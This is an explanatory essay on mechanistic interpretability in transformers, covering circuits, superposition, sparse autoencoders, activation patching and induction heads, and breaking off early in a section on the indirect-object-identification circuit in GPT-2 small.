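# Reverse-engineering circuits in transformers: how individual model behaviours are explained, and where the method stops in convolutional vision models

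## What a circuit is, and how a transformer is built

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The people who build a network choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so researchers have to recover it from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: take the network apart into simpler pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does, and test the hypothesis.

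The hypothesis is usually a circuit, which is a part of a trained network, made up of components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits in terms of graphs. Everything the model computes on an input can be drawn as nodes joined by arrows that show which results feed into which. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of those nodes and arrows that is thought to produce the behaviour in question. The idea began with vision networks in *Zoom In* (2020), and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied it to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

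Given the words "Nobel Peace", a language model continues with "Prize". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit in which only two parts of the model matter for this behaviour. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". A real circuit would be much messier. The explanation identifies the parts and what passes between them. It also implies that if someone disables the head, the neuron will stop responding, even though both words are still in the prompt.

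A heat map of important inputs, usually called a saliency map, explains much less than a circuit does. It would correctly highlight "Nobel" and "Peace" but wouldn't show how the model combines them. It may also depend little on the model itself. Barez and colleagues cite work that found some attribution methods insensitive to the network's parameters. Correlations have a different weakness, which is that information can be present in a network without any later layer using it. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal activity whether "Nobel" appeared earlier. Even if the probe does this perfectly, that alone doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the information.

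### One token's path through a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process the token "Peace" in "Nobel Peace", the model first looks it up in a table and gets its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. "Nobel", one position to the left, has its own residual stream.

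The vector then goes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention layer holds several attention heads that run in parallel. At the position of "Peace", each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over this position and the earlier ones that add up to one. The head takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at "Peace". Only attention heads can bring information about "Nobel" to this position. Elhage and colleagues separate a head's computation into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies.

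The MLP handles one position at a time. It feeds the residual stream vector into a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights maps the neurons' outputs back to the width of the residual stream, and the MLP adds the result to the stream too. For an incoming vector h and nonlinear function σ, this result is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the Ws and bs are learned weights.

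After the last block, the model compares the final vector at "Peace" with one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, which is that token's score as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Heads and MLPs both add to the residual stream, and neither overwrites it (though a component can cancel what is there by adding its negative). For a model with L blocks, the final vector is therefore a plain sum:

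h_final = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h₀ is the embedding, aₖ the output of the k-th attention layer, which is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, and mₖ the output of the k-th MLP. The logit for "Prize" is the dot product of h_final with a fixed vector u, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products:

logit(Prize) = u·h₀ + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + … + u·a_L + u·m_L

Each component therefore directly raises or lowers the score of "Prize" by a specific amount. In the toy circuit, these amounts might be 0.5 from the embedding, 0.1 from the copying head, 5.0 from the MLP that contains the "Nobel Peace" neuron and −0.6 from everything else, for a logit of 5.0. Even the embedding term can have a recognisable function. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that in larger models this direct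 route often represents word pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Transformers rescale the residual stream before components read from it, an operation called layer normalisation, so the sum is exact only when the scaling factor is fixed for the given input. More importantly, these numbers measure only direct contributions. The copying head scores only 0.1 in the example, but without it the neuron would have no "Nobel" to respond to and the 5.0 would disappear. To find components that work through other components, researchers have to intervene on the network.

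### Features, and neurons that respond to unrelated things

Before intervening, though, researchers have to decide what the parts are. Unlike the invented neuron, real neurons often respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A circuit diagram that included this neuron would explain very little. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads can be just as mixed.

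Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activity that each represent one recognisable property of the input or output. A direction need not match any single neuron. For example, Korean text might shift a layer's activity along one direction and HTTP requests might shift it along another, and a neuron that contributes to both directions will respond to both kinds of text.

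The leading explanation for the mixing is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, which uses a single number. The number is +1 when the text is Korean, −1 when it is an HTTP request and 0 when it is neither. A later layer can recover "Korean" by applying a ReLU to the number, and "HTTP" by flipping the sign first. This fails only when both properties are present, because the number is then 0 and both seem absent. If each property occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, both occur together in one input in 10,000. The scheme works because the features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

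In the same example, a linear probe, which only scales and shifts the number, can never explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become. So a poor score from such a probe doesn't show that the feature is missing.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that networks can learn arrangements like this in training. They gave a tiny network two dimensions to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Directions that aren't at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This is called interference. It is easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are almost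 at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain that superposition causes the mixed neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and neurons can become mixed in other ways. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can be at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a model with a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input, each with a different correct next token. The model's prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one kind of input and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training would favour the mixed neuron.

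In either case the practical task is to find the directions, and the common tool is sparse dictionary learning, usually by means of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, the dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activity on one input, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and each fᵢ is that feature's strength, which is never negative and should mostly be zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ.

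The penalty is needed because a dictionary can rebuild the same activity in more than one way. Suppose the activity has two dimensions and the dictionary holds three directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If the activity on some input is (−1, 1.74), two units of d₂ rebuild it exactly. Three units of d₂ plus one unit each of d₁ and d₃ also rebuild it, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The strengths sum to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which has only one active feature.

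Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Most of what they found there was far easier to interpret than the neurons. (Transcoders use the same kind of dictionary to imitate what an MLP computes, where an autoencoder only redescribes activity at one point.)

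The entries of such a dictionary are not necessarily the network's true parts. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Some features also have gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific "short" feature responds instead. Shi and colleagues cite a result that casts doubt on the standard scores, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A feature with a convincing label therefore still has to pass a causal test before it can be considered part of a circuit.

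### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest causal test is ablation, which means knocking out a component and seeing how the output changes. Some researchers set the component's activity to zero, others to its average over many inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recounts the objection that both choices push the model into states that no real input would produce. If the output then changes, the unnatural state may be the cause. Ablation is also imprecise. If a component carries the information that the text is English, that it concerns a building and that the building is the Colosseum, zeroing the component destroys all three.

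Activation patching replaces the component's activity with its activity on another input. The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Let the clean prompt be "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in the city of". The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activity, then runs it on the corrupted prompt but swaps in the saved output of one MLP at the position of the landmark. With invented numbers:

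| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Corrupted prompt | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Corrupted prompt with one clean MLP output | 13.5 | 11 | +2.5 |

The logit difference is 6 higher in the clean run than in the corrupted run. Patching this one MLP output raised it from −2 to +2.5, a change of 4.5, which restored 4.5/6, or 75 percent, of the gap.

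Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for this direction of patching, which puts clean activity into a corrupted run, and "noising" for the reverse. Noising the same MLP might lower the difference from +4 to +2.5, a loss of only 25 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The two percentages need not agree, because they measure the effects of different interventions.

Patching only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about a landmark's city, so a component that registers "this is a landmark" or "the answer is a city" behaves identically in both runs. Patching will miss that component even if the model needs it. To find the components that select which fact to recall, one would instead pair "is in the city of" with "is in the country of".

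Logit differences suit this work because components add to the residual stream, and therefore approximately to the logits. Probabilities are harder to interpret because the same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. However, the corrupted run favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the "Paris" logit and look like a partial recovery of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. In the table, the rise in the "Rome" logit accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 gained in the logit difference, which suggests that most of the recovery is real.

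### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant parts

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component or corrupting its activity breaks the behaviour, and noising tests for this. A component is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back in a corrupted run, which denoising tests. The sufficiency test for a whole circuit is more demanding. Researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour survives.

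Noising and denoising give different results in the "Nobel Peace" circuit when the corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising either the copying head or the neuron destroys the prediction of "Prize", so both are necessary. Denoising the head doesn't restore the prediction, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which the corrupted prompt doesn't contain. Denoising the neuron fully restores it, because the neuron's clean activity already includes the effect of everything upstream. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment would find the neuron but miss the head.

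Redundant components show the reverse pattern, in which restoring one has an effect but removing it alone does not. Suppose components A and B both detect the Colosseum, and a later component C adds 4 to the logit difference in favour of "Rome" if at least one of them is active. If only A is noised, B still triggers C, and if only B is noised, A does. Neither component is therefore necessary. Noising both removes the 4, and restoring either one in a corrupted run brings all of it back. Both components matter, but a search that removes one part at a time would discard them as irrelevant.

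Researchers have found this in real models, where backup heads contribute little until another head is disabled and then take over part of its work. The compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still shows an effect but understates its size. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup offset about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, ablating a component that normally adds 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.9.

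Partly for this reason, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance. A simplified stand-in can also pass the sufficiency test by giving the same outputs as the original network while computing them differently. Faithfulness, meaning how well a proposed circuit matches what the original model computes, is measured by several tests that don't always agree. Shi and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for accounts that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to.

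### One prompt, one task, a whole model

Circuit explanations also differ in scope. Some explain the model's output on a single prompt, such as why it wrote "Rome". Attribution graphs, which trace contributions from feature to feature, are of this type. Such an explanation can be very detailed, down to single features, but it may not hold for the next prompt. Most current methods also trace the production of only one token, so a paragraph of output would need many explanations.

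Other explanations concern a task, such as naming the city of any landmark. Researchers assemble a set of prompts that require the task, average each component's effect over the set and keep the components that matter throughout. Averaging removes effects peculiar to individual prompts, but it can also hide that the model handles some prompts differently. The result only covers prompts like those in the set. A circuit that explains how the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" may not explain how it answers a question about the Colosseum in the middle of a long conversation.

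Explaining a whole model is harder. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues made the most progress with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They said they were still a very long way from fully reverse-engineering large models. They left out the MLPs partly because they had had much less success understanding them. Dictionaries of features have since made MLPs easier to study, but the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes complete mechanistic understanding as an aim that some researchers pursue and others have set aside for narrower goals.

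## Copying a repeated name: the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

Suppose a language model reads "When Aunt Sally calls, Aunt". "Sally" is a good guess for the next word because it followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The same rule works for surnames, variable names in code and any other phrase that a document repeats. In small transformers with attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found the circuit that applies this rule, which uses two attention heads in different layers. They found it mostly by algebra, multiplying out the model's weights along every route from the input to the output.

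### Splitting a head in two

Their models typically had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each head works in 64 dimensions and has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, are 64 × 768 and turn a residual stream vector into a query, a key and a value. The fourth, W_O, is 768 × 64 and maps the result back to the width of the stream.

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. The score for attending from position i to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

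scoreᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

A softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The head averages the values using these weights and applies W_O:

outputᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

Queries and keys matter only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and values only through W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK defines the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and W_OV defines its OV circuit, which determines what it copies. Both matrices are 768 × 768 but have a rank of at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. Two heads can therefore easily avoid affecting each other.

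The split lets a researcher study what the heads copy separately from why they attend where they do. The researcher runs the model once on a text, saves every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the softmax inside the heads is the only nonlinear step (if one ignores normalisation), so the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

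### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

A model with no layers at all has just two matrices, the embedding matrix W_E (768 × 50,000, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens) and the unembedding matrix W_U (50,000 × 768), which turns a vector into logits. If tᵢ is a column of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position i, then

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ

The product W_U W_E is a table of token pairs that can at best approximate how often one token follows another.

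Adding one attention layer adds the heads' outputs to the stream before the unembedding. Multiplying out gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

Each term is now a complete path from an input token to the logits. One path goes directly through the residual stream, and each of the 12 heads adds another. For each head, the OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, is a table of the scores with which each token attends to each earlier one. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

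Such a head can express a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens with a gap after the first. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". The QK circuit relates "keep" to the current token and the OV circuit relates "keep" to the next one, but nothing relates all three. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

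Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for a crude kind of copying. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised those tokens' scores. Such a head might attend from "Aunt" to an earlier "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt". But it would do so just as readily if the text were about a neighbour called Sally and an aunt called Ruth, since nothing at the position of "Sally" records which word came before it.

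Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing what it means to query a large database. They understand every part of the algorithm, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind. A single table entry also can't show how strongly "Aunt" attends to "Sally", because attention weights must add up to one and so each weight depends on everything else in the text.

### Three ways for heads to combine

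A second attention layer adds more than 12 paths, because its heads read a stream that the first layer's heads have already changed. Multiplying out the logits now gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths: the direct one, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. A second-layer head's score for a pair of positions is also a sum of 169 terms, because the vector at each position is the embedding plus 12 head outputs.

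A first-layer head can change the query, key or value used by a second-layer head that attends from the final "Aunt". In query composition, the first-layer head writes to the position of the final "Aunt", changing the query and so what the later head matches. In key composition, it writes to an earlier position such as "Sally", changing the key there, which determines whether the later head attends to that position. In value composition, what it writes at "Sally" becomes part of the value that the later head moves to the final "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues call chains of value composition virtual attention heads, because they behave like additional heads with their own attention patterns and OV matrices.

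To test whether the 144 virtual heads mattered, researchers ran a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns fixed. In one run, they saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, so no head could read another's output. In the next, they added the saved outputs back. Any remaining difference in loss (prediction error) from the full model had to come from the virtual heads, and it was small. The second-layer heads, acting individually, mattered most.

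Key composition, mainly with a single first-layer head, made these heads different from heads in one-layer models. The original diagram showed almost no other composition, partly because of a bug in the code. In the corrected version, two of the second-layer heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

That first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, so it is called a previous-token head. At the position of "Sally", it records that the previous token was "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", a second-layer head compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at "Sally" matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Sally". Elhage and colleagues named this second-layer head an induction head.

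A toy example with invented numbers shows each step. The vocabulary is the four distinct words in "When Aunt Sally calls, Aunt" and the comma. The residual stream has ten dimensions, five that record each position's own token and five that start empty. The previous-token head copies the previous token's identity into the empty five. The induction head gives a score of 6 to any position where that copied token matches the current token, and 0 to all others.

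| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Score from the final "Aunt" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When | none | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | Aunt | When | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | Sally | Aunt | 6 | 98.8% |
| 4 | calls | Sally | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | , | calls | 0 | 0.2% |
| 6 | Aunt | , | 0 | 0.2% |

The weight on "Sally" is e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 403/408. Suppose the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of an attended token, scaled by the attention weight. The logit for "Sally" then rises by 4.94, and the logit for every other token rises by less than 0.03. If nothing else affects the logits, the model gives "Sally" a probability of 97 percent.

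Now remove the previous-token head. The marks disappear, all six scores are 0 and the induction head attends equally to every position. "Aunt" gains 1.67 because it occupies two positions, and the other tokens gain 0.83 each. The probability of "Sally" falls to 16 percent, behind "Aunt" at 37 percent. Like the copying head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the previous-token head matters because of what a later component does with its output. (Real induction heads handle a failed match better. They attend to the first token of the text, from which they copy almost nothing.)

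The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together couldn't help, but the heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier repetition.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

Attention patterns on a few texts can't show what a head does in general, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also tests for copying in the weights. A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Each OV table has 2.5 billion entries, so the paper summarizes it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the combination consists of plural nouns and the eigenvalue is positive, attending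 to plural nouns raises the logits of plural nouns. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones is evidence of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying.

The theory predicts that an induction head's OV table has positive eigenvalues, because the head copies. It predicts the same for the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head, because a mark has to match the same token. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong key composition, but they argued that this didn't make the result circular, because strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

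Positive eigenvalues still don't prove that a head copies every token. They add up to the sum of each token's effect on its own logit, so they guarantee copying only on average. Suppose attending to token A changes the logits of A and B by −1 and −2, and attending to B changes them by +3 and +4. This table has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to A lowers A's own logit. The test also describes only what a head would do if it attended to a token, not how much the model's predictions on ordinary text depend on the head.

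Elhage and colleagues had no way to extract features from superposition at the time, and they used eigenvalues partly as a substitute. Chris Olah, a co-author, restated the circuit in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025). Each feature X has two related features: prev(X), which is active when X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model produce X. A previous-token head converts X into prev(X). An induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one, and its OV circuit converts X into say(X). In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the induction head matches the second "Aunt" with prev("Aunt") at "Sally" and outputs say("Sally").

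In this description, both tables should be roughly diagonal, with each feature linked mainly to its own counterpart, and a matrix like that has positive eigenvalues. The 2021 test worked in small models because token embeddings roughly served as the features of the early layers and unembeddings as the say(X) features of the late ones. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like informal remarks at a lab meeting, but it makes clear that explaining the copied name requires both the QK match and the OV copy. Attribution graphs that take attention patterns as given leave out the QK match, so they fail on this prompt. A July 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* adds the missing step.

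### What the framework leaves out

The framework's most serious omission is the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The framework can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads in ordinary models read from MLPs or feed into them. MLPs are also nonlinear, so a model that contains them can't be multiplied out into a sum of paths.

The algebra also leaves out layer normalisation. The neighbouring weights can absorb most of that operation, but not the rescaling that differs from input to input. This rescaling prevents a direct comparison of the importance of paths through different sets of layers.

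And the same behaviour can come from different weights. GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, which the models described here don't, and this permits another way to build an induction head. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and brings back its position. The later head then attends one place to the right of that position, where "Sally" is. This uses query composition and needs no mark at "Sally". (Induction heads also occur in GPT-2 as parts of a larger circuit that chooses between names.)

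### The change early in training

Tracing weights in this way was impractical for larger models with MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). With this definition, the researchers could search for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training.

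They wanted to know how far these heads account for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower loss further into the text means the context is helping.

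In models with at least two layers, this ability appeared suddenly, usually after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no induction heads and no bump, and never gained much in-context learning.

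The changes in individual predictions looked like what induction heads would produce. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning coincide, but they may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position, in a proportion that the model learns. This replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough to form an induction head. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they had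 without it.

The most direct evidence came from ablation. Removing induction heads one at a time from small attention-only models showed that they provided almost all of the in-context learning. The weights also show how these heads work, so the causal evidence is supported by a mechanism. In small models with MLPs, the ablations also reduced in-context learning, but the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret because some of the learning could come from MLPs and heads working together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-size models. Their evidence there was the coincidence in training, with no more than 15 saved snapshots per model, and a resemblance to the small models. They therefore rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

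The alternative they found most plausible was that the sudden change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then form alongside other combinations of heads, and in a large model those other combinations could contribute more than the induction heads.

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than repeat text. One attended from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in its English and French versions. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues suggested that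 the same match-and-copy mechanism could work on abstract properties as well as on exact tokens. But these were a few selected heads, so we can't tell from them how much of in-context learning works this way.

### Later tests

"In-context learning" also commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". It can't copy that answer from the prompt, so it is much less obvious that an induction head would help.

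Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and checked whether the probability of the correct answer rose. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

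Ablating either type of head reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples, but some heads scored highly as both types. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2 percent of function vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy considerably. On the older measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. The few-shot finding therefore counts against extending the 2022 ablation results to few-shot learning in large models, but it doesn't overturn those results, because they measured something else.

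Induction heads might still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in one family of models, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy makes it easier to learn the more complex mechanism.

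Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by removing the reward for copying. They trained billion-parameter models as usual, but left a token out of the loss if the model could have predicted it by matching an earlier pair. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt Sally", the second "Sally" would be left out. This excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than in an ordinary model, and the sudden change never took place. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the result.

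The model trained without the copying reward still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, averaging 19.5 percent accuracy over 34 such tasks, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from repeating an answer that another example in the prompt shared. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the model trained without the copying reward scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. Function vector heads also developed in the model trained without the reward and remained important, which counts against the idea that they need a strong induction stage first.

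The result is good evidence that this kind of in-context learning doesn't need the abrupt transition, but it doesn't show that induction heads contribute nothing. Copying was weaker in these models but still present, and one head had a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the ordinary model. Both models had low accuracy, and the main comparison uses one training run of each. Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the 2022 measure using only tokens that copying can't predict. The sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared, so much of what looked like the start of general in-context learning was probably the model learning to copy.

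The evidence that induction heads matter for copying has held up better. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a built-in copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied better than ordinary ones but developed only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models developed 13 to 15, as one would expect if the heads form because copying is useful.

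Individual induction heads are often less important than the group. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated only the strongest induction head in several small models. This clearly reduced copying in some of them but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, and ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Backup heads could explain the weak effects, but the MLP result suggests that an account based on attention alone can miss a lot.

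Models also seem to have more than one way to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or names, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The word-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating single words, so some of the more abstract behaviour that Olsson and colleagues saw may come from these heads.

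The importance of induction heads also depends on the position in the text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did in all three models tested. For ordinary prediction over a context of 4,096 tokens, the harm from ablating function vector heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the harm from ablating induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more than function vector heads in two of the models, one that had gained layers during training and one that ran some of its layers repeatedly.

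## Picking the right name in a sentence: a circuit in GPT-2, found by hand and by search

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it has to detect that "John" has already appeared twice and choose the other name. An induction head would not help, because it would suggest "the", the word that followed the earlier "to". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this task is done by GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

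The researchers built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Its average probability was only 49 percent, because many other words can follow "to".

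A simple rule would solve this task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice and output what remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this.

### Measuring one route at a time

Each head makes a direct contribution to the logit difference, just as components did to the logit of "Prize" in the toy circuit. If h is the head's output at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that turn the stream into the two logits, then

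direct contribution = h·(u_Mary − u_John)

This is now called direct logit attribution. It needs only one run of the model, but it misses heads that act through other heads.

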